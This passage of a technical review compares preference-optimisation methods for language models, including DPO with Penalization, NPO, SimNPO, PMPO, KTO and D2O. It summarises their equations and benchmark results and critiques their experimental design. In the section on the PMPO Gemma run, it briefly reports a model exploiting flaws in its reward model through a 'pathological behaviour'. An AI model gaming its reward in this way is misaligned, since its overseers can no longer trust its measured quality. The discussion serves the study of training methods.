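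They tested it by picking groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and running DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest groups it rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall, although earlier work had blamed it for the problem. A model can represent two responses similarly because they share words, as with Yuan and colleagues' suffixes, but evidently it can also do so when they share few. Length also matters, as the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs, which fits the earlier point about long gradients.

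When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Less training can't explain the rise, since that alone would have left the rates near where they started. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. The filter disproportionately removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals. A negative-sample term that penalises the rejected response in such pairs would raise $d_l$ where the existing push does the most harm.

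The refusal experiment is close to a worst case. DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement there is often benign. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by the chosen one has a fair chance of going to another. By contrast, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that this is because only a few responses to such problems are correct.

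## Adding a penalty on a third response to DPO

Sun's method, DPO with Penalization, applies the ordinary DPO loss to the stored pair and adds a penalty on a third response, the one the reference model would generate. The four penalty formulas in common use differ in how strongly they push the model away from a response and in whether the push fades once the response has become unlikely.

### Four penalties

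Let $p$ be the probability the policy gives to an unwanted response of $n$ tokens, and $p_t$ the probability it gives to the token at position $t$. A penalty's push is the derivative of its loss with respect to the log-probability it acts on. If the penalty acted on the stored rejected response, it would add this amount to $d_l$.

| Penalty | Loss | Push per unit of log-probability |
|---|---|---|
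| Gradient ascent | $\log p$ | $1$ |
| Unlikelihood, for each token | $-\log(1-p_t)$ | $p_t/(1-p_t)$ |
| NPO | $-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)$ | $2\,\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)$ |
| SimNPO | $-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\frac{\beta}{n}\log p-\gamma\big)$ | $\frac{2}{n}\,\sigma\big(\frac{\beta}{n}\log p+\gamma\big)$ |

Gradient ascent maximises the usual training loss, $-\log p$, instead of minimising it. It pushes down on a response just as hard when the model is already unlikely to produce it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried it on TOFU, a test of machine unlearning in which a model must forget some of 200 invented authors it has just learned about. The model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

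An older penalty does fade as the probability falls. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added $-\log(1-p_t)$ to the ordinary loss for each token the model should avoid. The push is 9 at a probability of 0.9, 1 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.01. The penalty has to work token by token, because a whole response's probability is so small that the push would be practically zero, even for text the model is quite inclined to write.

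Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. In greedy continuations from their baseline, which was trained on Wikipedia articles, 44% of four-word sequences were duplicates, against 0.6% in human text. Penalising tokens that had already occurred in the context reduced this to 28%. They then ran another 1,500 updates, about half of which penalised the model's own greedy continuations, and the figure fell to 6%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Sun's later method closely resembles this second stage. The large difference is that Sun penalises every token of the greedy response, while Welleck and colleagues penalised only those inside a repeated sequence.

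Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a replacement for gradient ascent. NPO treats each text to be forgotten as a rejected response and drops the chosen response from the DPO loss. The weight on each response's gradient starts at 1, because the policy starts out equal to the reference model, and approaches zero as the response becomes much less likely than it was. With a very small $\beta$, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

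Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO's push depends on how far a response's probability has fallen and ignores how likely the response is. In the first steps every response gets a push near 1, so NPO starts out like gradient ascent. In their runs, it caused a larger early loss of general performance than their alternative, SimNPO, which drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. The gain was small on TOFU, where general performance fell from 0.62 before unlearning to 0.57 with NPO and 0.58 with SimNPO, though SimNPO also forgot better. On a test with books, the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 67 to 24 with NPO and 48 with SimNPO.

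A response of 100 tokens that all have the same probability shows which penalties fade. Each figure is the push on one token's log-probability, with $\beta=0.05$ for NPO and $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0$ for SimNPO.

| | Likely: 0.8 per token in policy and reference | Pushed down: 0.1 in policy, 0.8 in reference | Never likely: 0.1 in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
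| NPO | 1 | 0.00006 | 1 |
| SimNPO | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Sizes can't be compared between rows because each penalty has its own multiplier in the full loss. Within each row, once training has pushed the likely response down, unlikelihood weakens by a factor of 36, NPO by about 16,000 and SimNPO by only five. NPO's weakness is in the last column, where it pushes at full strength and risks causing the squeezing effect. A greedy response doesn't start in that column, so in Sun's method the difference between NPO and SimNPO matters mainly later in training.

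NPO and SimNPO are both still regularly used in unlearning. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) treats NPO as a stabilised gradient ascent, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) evaluates SimNPO. In unlearning, the penalty is often paired with a retain loss, which is ordinary training on material the model should keep. When Zhang and colleagues made a model forget 10% of the TOFU authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed their test of forgetting while preserving most of the model's general performance. In Sun's method the DPO loss has to take the place of the retain loss, and it is a poor substitute because it may also lower the probability of the chosen response.

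### The method step by step

Before training, the reference model generates a greedy response $y_g$ to every prompt in the preference data. The trainer stores these responses and does not update them, so they reflect the model's behaviour at the start of training and may differ from what it would generate later.

For each stored pair, training then computes the policy's plain margin,

$$r=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),$$

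and treats it as a constant, so that no gradient flows through it. If $r$ is positive, the policy already ranks the chosen response above the rejected one and the pair gets ordinary DPO. If $r$ is negative, a gate opens and the penalty on $y_g$ joins the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[r<0]\,f(r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pen}}(y_g)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and the function $f(r)$ makes it depend on how badly the policy misranks the pair. For $f(r)$, Sun tried a constant, $-r$, $\sqrt{-r}$ (with a small constant under the root) and $r^2$. For $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pen}}$, Sun tried unlikelihood, NPO and SimNPO. The best combination on both models used SimNPO. Sun compared the choices of $f(r)$ on Llama, where $-r$ worked best.

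The reasoning behind the gate is that a policy that misranks a pair is wrong about that prompt, so its most likely answer is probably wrong too. The pair provides only indirect evidence about $y_g$, because nothing in the loss compares $y_g$ with $y_w$ or $y_l$.

The penalty can easily be larger than the DPO push. Suppose $r=-20$ and the greedy response has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2. With Sun's best settings for Llama ($\lambda=1$, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=1$ in the penalty), the push against $y_g$ is $20\times\frac{2}{400}\times\sigma(0.8)\approx0.07$. DPO's push on each stored response starts at $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.005 for $\beta=0.01$. Sun doesn't report the $\beta$ of the DPO loss, so the actual ratio is unknown. But on badly misranked pairs, the model may well be learning mainly from the third response.

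### Results on AlpacaEval 2.0

Sun trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and compared the method with DPO and two DPO variants, SimPO and AlphaDPO. SimPO replaces DPO's reference-relative reward with the average log-probability per token and requires a fixed margin between the two responses. AlphaDPO adapts that margin to each pair. Lengths are in characters.

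| Model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 39.49 | 41.84 | 1,909 |
| | SimPO | 37.65 | 44.01 | 1,763 |
| | AlphaDPO | 33.05 | 41.48 | 1,675 |
| | DPO with Penalization | 47.57 | 46.35 | 2,057 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DPO | 70.40 | 66.90 | 1,900 |
| | SimPO | 66.12 | 73.08 | 1,754 |
| | AlphaDPO | 65.32 | 74.90 | 1,682 |
| | DPO with Penalization | 73.76 | 78.22 | 1,970 |

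In length-controlled win rate, the method beats DPO by 4.5 points on Llama and 11.3 on Gemma. Its lead over the best baseline is smaller, at 2.3 points over SimPO on Llama and 3.3 over AlphaDPO on Gemma. Models trained with it also write the longest responses. On Llama they are 8% longer than DPO's and 17% longer than SimPO's, and on Gemma they are 4% and 12% longer. Nearly half of the raw win-rate gain over DPO on Llama disappears under length control. Length can still affect the corrected score, so the small lead over SimPO on Llama is doubtful.

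The baselines also need checking. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) and *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) report scores for the same starting models on the same benchmark, apparently with the same preference data.

| Length-controlled win rate | Reported by Sun | Reported by Wu and colleagues | Reported by Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 41.8 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama, SimPO | 44.0 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
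| Llama, AlphaDPO | 41.5 | 46.6 | |
| Llama, DPO with Penalization | 46.4 | | |
| Gemma, DPO | 66.9 | 70.4 | |
| Gemma, SimPO | 73.1 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Gemma, AlphaDPO | 74.9 | 73.4 | |
| Gemma, DPO with Penalization | 78.2 | | |

Most of the figures agree to within a point or two, except the AlphaDPO score on Llama. Wu and colleagues obtained 46.6 with AlphaDPO, their own method, which is five points more than Sun obtained with it and slightly more than Sun's own method scored. If Wu's figure is right, the penalty has no lead on Llama.

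Sun probably swapped two columns when copying the DPO scores on Gemma. Wu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 70.4 and a raw win rate of 66.9, and Sun's row has the same two numbers the other way round. It is also Sun's only Gemma row with a higher raw rate than length-controlled rate, and its entries are rounder than the rest. With the columns corrected, the gain over DPO on Gemma would be 7.8 points, not 11.3. (DPO would still beat AlphaDPO there on raw win rate and lose to it after length control, but both margins would be smaller.) The lead over AlphaDPO on Gemma is unaffected and holds against either paper's AlphaDPO score, which makes Gemma the stronger half of the evidence.

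### How Sun chose the settings

Sun's main results use the settings that scored highest on AlpacaEval 2.0 in a grid search. The same 805 prompts were therefore used both to choose the settings and to measure the result. This inflates the scores, because the top score in a search is partly due to luck. If twenty settings were equally good and each score had independent noise of one point, the best would score almost two points above the average.

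Sun doesn't say how many settings the search covered, but lists the top five for each model. On Gemma, their scores range from 76.8 to 78.2, so even the fifth is about two points above AlphaDPO. On Llama, they range from 43.5 to 46.4. The fifth is below SimPO, and the fourth is only 0.3 points above it. So a typical good setting on Llama does about as well as SimPO, and the reported lead depends on choosing the best one.

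Sun reports no repeated training runs or error bars. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 46% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points from the sampling of prompts alone. Comparing two models on the same prompts cancels some of that error, but training with different random seeds adds further variation. A two-point difference between single runs is therefore weak evidence. An eight-point difference, roughly the corrected gain over DPO on Gemma, is very unlikely to be noise, although selection may have enlarged it.

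AlpacaEval is also the only benchmark, and a penalty on a model's habitual answers could easily make the model worse at something AlpacaEval doesn't test. Sun lists reasoning, factuality and safety among the tests still to be done. A mathematics test would be informative because the greedy solution to many problems is correct, and penalising it could lower accuracy.

### Which penalty, and how strong?

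On Llama, plain DPO scored 41.84. With an added penalty, the best SimNPO setting scored 46.35, the best NPO setting 43.94 and the best unlikelihood setting 41.36. The unlikelihood penalty clearly didn't help, though the half-point drop is too small to mean much by itself and the model's raw win rate was marginally higher than DPO's.

The best unlikelihood setting was also very weak. Its multiplier was $\lambda=0.01$, and Sun's version of the penalty averages over the tokens of the response, as SimNPO does. If the tokens in a response each have a probability of about 0.8, the best SimNPO setting pushes a token's logit roughly 34 times as hard as the best unlikelihood setting. So the unlikelihood run was nearly the same as plain DPO, and it scored as you would expect.

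The search probably selected such a weak penalty because unlikelihood pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives high probability. A push on a token's log-probability reaches the logit multiplied by $1-p_t$. For unlikelihood the product is $p_t$, so a token with probability 0.99 gets almost the full push. NPO and SimNPO act on the whole response at once, and their push on each logit is proportional to $1-p_t$, so a token at 0.5 gets fifty times as much as one at 0.99. Greedy text is full of tokens that are practically forced, such as the second half of a word or a closing bracket. Unlikelihood penalises these most, while the other two act mainly on tokens that had plausible alternatives. Welleck and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting the bad tokens beforehand. A stronger unlikelihood penalty on every token of a greedy response would probably break grammar before it changed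 the substance of the answer, though Sun reports no run that tests this.

The comparison of the weights $f(r)$ is harder to interpret. Sun takes the highest score, 46.35 for $f(r)=-r$, as a sign that the penalty should be proportional to the ranking error. The four scores, in order of steepness, are 45.16 for the constant, 44.17 for the square root, 46.35 for the linear weight and 45.12 for the quadratic. If steepness mattered as Sun suggests, the square root should have scored between the constant and the linear weight, but it scored lowest. The constant and quadratic weights differ by a factor of 400 at $r=-20$, yet scored within 0.05 points of each other. Differences of one or two points between these runs look like noise, which presumably affects the main comparison too.

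### DPPO, the earlier version

Sun first tried the idea in 2025, in a Stanford reinforcement-learning course project, under the name Direct Preference and Penalization Optimization (DPPO). Like the later version, DPPO penalised a cached greedy response from the reference model when the policy misranked the stored pair. Sun used a much smaller model, a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and fine-tuned it on chat data first. The preference pairs came from the original UltraFeedback and were therefore off-policy. Sun used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to compare each trained model with the fine-tuned starting model.

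Sun tested three penalties, which were gradient ascent, unlikelihood, and a term inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss that uses the greedy response's log-probability relative to the reference model. Training with them gave win rates of 89.3%, 89.8% and 89.0% respectively, compared with 75.9% for plain DPO. Unlikelihood reached 87.9% after 8,000 of the 60,000 pairs, more than DPO achieved with all of them. When Sun ran ordinary DPO after the unlikelihood training, the win rate rose to 97.7%.

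The 2026 paper drops gradient ascent and the third penalty, and adds NPO and SimNPO. It also uses models about sixteen times as large and a standard benchmark that controls for length. Unlikelihood scored 14 points above DPO in the course project but half a point below it in the 2026 paper. Several differences between the studies might explain this change. The course project did not correct for length, and its judge was a reward model with its own biases. It also measured win rate against the starting model, which is much easier to raise than win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. Its 0.5-billion-parameter model also had many more faults to remove.

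The experiments also differ in where the stored pairs came from. Sun's argument from off-policy data fits the course project but mostly doesn't fit the later experiments, which used datasets released by Meng and colleagues. They built such datasets by having the instruction-tuned model itself answer each UltraFeedback prompt five times and a reward model pick the best and worst answers. The rejected response is therefore already one of the model's own mistakes. The greedy response still differs from a sampled one, but it doesn't supply the missing view of the policy's behaviour that Sun describes. The gains were large with off-policy pairs and smaller with nearly on-policy pairs, which is consistent with Sun's argument, but any of the other changes could also explain the difference.

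### What the gate selects

The gate sums log-probabilities over whole responses, which favours short ones. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.35, and the rejected one has 300 tokens with an average of −0.40. The policy already gives the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token, but the sums are −140 and −120, so $r=-20$, the gate opens, and the linear weight multiplies the penalty by 20.

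Meng and colleagues warned about this bias and designed SimPO to divide by length to avoid it. Without the division, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on a Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the output became long and repetitive. Sun divides by length in the SimNPO penalty but not in the gate, so the penalty falls disproportionately on prompts where the chosen response was the longer one. Training the model away from its usual answer on those prompts may be part of why its responses grew longer, although no experiment isolates this effect.

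Sun doesn't report how often the gate opened, but other measurements allow a rough estimate. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed the same summed margin on UltraFeedback and found it negative for about 45% of pairs. Their reference model had already been trained by SimPO, and weaker reference models misranked more pairs. For pairs sampled from the model itself, Wu and colleagues found that the reference model's margin fluctuated without clearly separating chosen from rejected responses, which is unsurprising because both come from the same source. At the start of training, then, the gate probably opens for roughly half of the prompts, and which ones depends a good deal on length and chance.

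*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that most preference-trained models rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, and that DPO is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. The penalty on $y_g$ doesn't act directly on the ranking either. Much of the data could therefore stay under penalty for the whole run, with only SimNPO's mild fade to limit it.

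Misranked pairs do have a claim to extra attention, because DPO can ease off on them too early. If the reference margin is −3 and the policy's margin has improved to −1, the policy is still wrong, but the margin relative to the reference model is +2. With $\beta=1$, DPO's weight on the pair has then dropped to 0.12, from 0.5 at the start. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their remedy, HyPO, sets the reference margin to zero whenever it is negative, which raises the weight in this example to 0.73. It needs no third response and no extra computation, and they report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO across several Llama and Mistral models. (With $\beta=0.01$ the same margins would leave DPO's weight almost unchanged, so the problem only arises when $\beta$ times the margin is large.)

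HyPO and DPO with Penalization change training on mostly the same pairs. HyPO strengthens the training signal on the stored responses, while DPO with Penalization adds a penalty on the greedy response. Nobody has compared the two in one experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gain from DPO with Penalization comes from using the greedy response and how much would come from any extra training signal on misranked pairs.

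### The missing controls

The simplest way to settle that would be to keep the gate, the weight and the SimNPO formula, but apply the penalty to the stored rejected response instead of $y_g$. If the win rate stayed the same, the third response would be unnecessary. Sun doesn't report this run, or one that adds another sampled response as a second rejected one, or one that applies the penalty without the gate (the constant-weight version still has it). The experiments compare different penalties and weights, but they don't compare the greedy target or the gate, the two ideas that distinguish the method, with alternatives.

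The control matters because a judge has found the rejected response worse than another answer, which gives it an advantage as a target over the unjudged greedy response $y_g$. Sun concedes that $y_g$ may be acceptable, and with Gemma it often must be. Before any further training, that model already had a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo of 51% in Meng and colleagues' evaluation and 49% in Wu and colleagues'. It is quite possible that $y_g$ resembles the chosen response when the same model wrote both. If it does, penalising $y_g$ also lowers the probability of the chosen response, through the same entanglement that links the chosen and rejected responses. Sun reports no log-probabilities that would show whether this happened.

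Gemma still gained from the penalty. Moving a model away from its default answers may help even when those answers are decent, provided that DPO also moves it towards responses the judge rates higher. Alternatively, the harm on prompts with good greedy responses may have been smaller than the benefit on the rest. Testing which explanation is right would take fairly little compute. The reward models that ranked the stored pairs could also score the greedy responses, and training could then penalise only those that score below the chosen response.

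## Separate terms for good responses, bad responses and the reference model

DPO with Penalization keeps the DPO loss and adds to it. Other methods drop the comparison within a pair and use separate terms for good responses, bad responses and closeness to the reference model. They can then train on any response labelled good or bad, even if nobody has judged another response to the same prompt. But DPO's updates shrink as the margin between the good and bad responses grows during training, so methods without that margin need another way to limit the push against bad responses.

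### Rewriting "good" as "not bad"

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derived an objective of this kind at Google DeepMind. They called it PMPO, after an older reinforcement-learning algorithm named MPO. The derivation starts from an imaginary filter: sample responses from the reference model and keep only the good ones. If a share $b$ of the reference model's responses to a prompt are bad, the filtered distribution is

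$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{1-b}$$

Training then makes the policy imitate $q$ by maximising the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from $q$. With plain accept-or-reject labels, this means fine-tuning on the accepted responses and ignoring the rejected ones.

To use them, replace $P(\text{good})$ with $1-P(\text{bad})$. The same average becomes

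$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log\pi_\theta]=\frac{1}{1-b}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi_\theta]-b\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi_\theta]\Big)$$

where the last average runs over the reference model's bad responses. The average over all the reference model's responses equals $-\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta]$ plus a constant. Dropping the constant and rescaling leaves

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi_\theta]-\frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta]$$

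So a term against bad responses comes out of the algebra together with a KL term, and the two have the same target as fine-tuning on good responses. PMPO combines both versions:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log\pi_\theta]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi_\theta]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta]$$

Training maximises this objective. The setting $\alpha$ divides the weight between good and bad responses, and $\beta$, which is not DPO's $\beta$, sets the strength of the KL term. The weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and they stay constant during training.

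### Why the bad-response term needs the KL term

On its own, the term against bad responses is the same gradient ascent that made models produce gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' unlearning experiments. As a bad response's probability approaches zero, $-\log\pi_\theta$ grows without limit, so the objective has no optimum.

The KL term counteracts the push away from bad responses. When $\alpha=0$, training uses only the bad responses. If half of the reference model's responses to a prompt are bad, the total weight on $\log\pi_\theta$ is then $\beta/2$ for the good half and $\beta/2-1$ for the bad half.

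- With $\beta=1$, the bad half's weight is −0.5. The objective is still unbounded.
- With $\beta=2$, its weight is zero. The best policy never gives a bad response and keeps the good ones in their old proportions.
- With $\beta=4$, the weights are 2 and 1, so a third of the policy's probability stays on bad responses.

The exact value is $\beta=1/b$, where $b$ is the fraction of responses to a prompt that are bad, so it varies from prompt to prompt. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with a constant. If only a tenth of the responses to a prompt are bad, the exact value is $\beta=10$, and a constant of 2 leaves the objective for that prompt unbounded. This would be a problem for a model that is already good at most things. It hardly arises in their main experiments, where $b$ is always one half because they label the better half of each group of samples as good and the worse half as bad.

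The direction of the KL divergence matters too. RLHF penalises $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, which stays finite even if the policy drops a response completely. PMPO instead penalises $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta]$, which becomes infinite if the policy drops anything the reference model might write. This penalty also works against the squeezing effect. In the earlier example, where tokens A, B and C had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a step that only pushed down the unlikely token C also made B less likely. If C is the only bad token and $\beta=10$, PMPO's optimum gives A 0.67 and B 0.33, which keeps their original 2:1 ratio.

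All this depends on a good estimate of the divergence. For a language model, Abdolmaleki and colleagues take a sampled response, compute the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, and add up the results. An estimate based only on the sampled tokens would miss most of the tokens that had gained probability. They list the need for a good estimate as a limitation of learning from negative feedback.

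Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, later used PMPO to train Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft inside a learned simulation of the game. They set $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$ but used RLHF's direction for the KL term instead of the reversed one. On a fixed dataset that objective would be unbounded. Dreamer 4, however, trains on actions sampled from its own current policy, so an action that has become unlikely is seldom sampled, and the push against it weakens. The agent was the first to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game, and did so in 0.7% of its hour-long test games. The reported baselines learned by imitation, so the result supports the reinforcement-learning stage as a whole but is little evidence for PMPO in particular.

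### Experiments on simulated control and robots

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested PMPO on standard mathematical test functions. Every version optimised them, including one trained only on bad samples. They then tested it on simulated bodies that had to run, stand, walk or handle objects. At each step the policy proposed four actions, and a learned value function marked the top two as good and the bottom two as bad. Learning from bad actions alone worked, provided the KL term was strong enough.

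They tested $\beta$ at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Training on bad actions alone needed a value above 1. Training on both kinds worked over a wider range, but needed a value above 0.5 for the best results on every task. Training on good actions alone was insensitive to $\beta$. The calculation above suggests a threshold of 2 for bad actions alone, but it assumes that a bad action is always bad. Labelling by rank makes many actions bad only some of the time, which lowers the threshold.

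The largest effect came from a robot-stacking task, in which a simulated arm arranges coloured blocks using camera images. The data were 140,000 stored episodes from an earlier training run. A value function trained on all of them labelled the steps in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected. Each step had one action with one label, so there were no pairs.

| Training signal | Average reward |
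|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted examples only | 27 |
| Accepted examples and imitation | 26 |
| Rejected examples and imitation | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The stored episodes stand in for samples from the reference model, so imitating them is the same as minimising the KL term, $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta]$. Many of these episodes were bad, and plain imitation copied them. Adding the accepted examples did not outweigh the bad episodes, but training against the rejected examples directly counteracted them.

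Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the dataset to make the effect strong, and that it might be weaker in more natural settings. They also leave out a simple control, in which the value function, having learned from all 140,000 episodes, labels them all and the policy imitates only the accepted steps. If that policy had scored near 93, the benefit would come from removing bad data and not from pushing the policy away from it.

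*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) also found that positive and negative feedback together beat either alone, in a simulated navigation task. The positive part dominated the loss early in training, and the negative part contributed more as the policy improved. This is plausible for language models too, because a weak policy's failures are too varied to show how it should improve.

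### The Gemma run and its exploited reward model

The language experiment used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 500,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as good and the bottom two as bad. Training lasted about 4,000 steps.

Training on good and bad responses together raised the reward faster than training on either kind alone, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe the result as competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst of the four responses. Training on bad responses alone also worked, but again only with a strong enough KL term. Their rule for stability is $\beta>1-\alpha$.

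The reward in these curves comes from the same reward model that labelled the responses, so it can't show whether the policy is exploiting that model. As an outside check, they had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original Gemma's on held-out prompts. The trained model won more often than not, but its win rate dropped partway through training, as it learned what they call "a pathological behaviour" that the reward model scored highly. The model trained on both signals reached that stage soonest.

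The model also learned fastest with both signals, so the early exploitation may reflect faster learning rather than a lower peak. The KL term kept training stable but did not prevent the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Anyone using the combined objective would need a second judge to decide when to stop training. The experiment also gives little reason to prefer PMPO to DPO when pairs are available. Each prompt had four scored responses, which are well suited to forming pairs, and the two methods performed about equally well with them.

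### KTO: a push that fades in both directions

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is an earlier method for single responses labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $r=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Each response has a utility, which training maximises:

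$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)&\text{if the response is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)&\text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. To save compute, KTO pairs prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, averages their $r$, and replaces a negative average with zero. No gradient flows through $z_0$, so unlike PMPO's KL term it doesn't pull the policy back toward the reference model. It only shifts the point at which the pushes on good and bad responses weaken.

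The push on a response is proportional to $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ with $u=\beta(r-z_0)$, so it is strongest at $r=z_0$. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls below 3% of its maximum when $r$ is 50 log units above or below $z_0$. A bad response that training has made very unlikely gets almost no further push, which resembles NPO. But a bad response that has become much more likely also gets almost no push, whereas NPO would push it at full strength. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such examples are often mislabelled, so ignoring them protects the model from noise. They concede that this may also reduce learning from examples that are hard but correct.

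*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* splits ordinary preference pairs into separate good and bad responses and compares KTO with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO did as well or better, with the largest gap on GSM8K. There, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback solved 53.5% of problems with KTO, 40.0% with DPO and 39.0% before either was applied. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one response per prompt, which halved the data and left no pairs. On another dataset, KTO won 65% of comparisons and DPO 60%, each with an uncertainty of nearly four points.

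KTO also worked when good examples were scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of them and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and still got a better 7-billion-parameter Llama model than with DPO on the full data.

These results don't mean that bad examples matter more than good ones, although prospect theory suggests that losses should weigh more than gains. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that KTO works because an "undesirable" label decisively excludes a region of possible responses, while a "desirable" one only weakly indicates a single good response. But either label applies to only one response, and its effect on others depends on how the model generalises. Based on their own tuning, Ethayarajh and colleagues instead recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, and suggest favouring the bad ones only for tasks such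 as preventing toxic output.

Separate utilities don't stop training on one response from affecting similar ones either, because both kinds of example still update the same model's parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that under KTO, good and bad responses both lose probability if the learning rate is too high. KTO's appeal is clearest when the responses in DPO's pairs are nearly identical. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025), the good and bad responses were software tool calls that often differed in a single parameter value, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

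### D2O: human negatives against the model's own samples

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, had a different reason to discard the chosen responses. In the safety datasets they examined, the preferred response was often only slightly less harmful than the rejected one, and sometimes toxic itself. People recognise harmful text more reliably than they recognise ideal text, so the rejected responses carry the better labels. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), keeps those and replaces each chosen response with $K$ responses sampled from the model. In its simplest form the loss is

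$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

This is still a comparison, but between one human-labelled bad response and an average over the model's own sampled responses. The samples act as anchors, roughly as PMPO's KL term does. Averaging also dilutes the effect of any harmful sample.

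Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on about 14,000 prompts with $K=11$. A reward model scored harmfulness (lower is better), and GPT-4 judged how often each model beat the original Alpaca.

| Method | Harmfulness | Win rate over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca before training | 1.36 | |
| Gradient ascent on human negatives | 1.21 | 20.1% |
| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | 32.4% |
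| DPO on human negatives and the model's samples | −2.97 | 52.4% |
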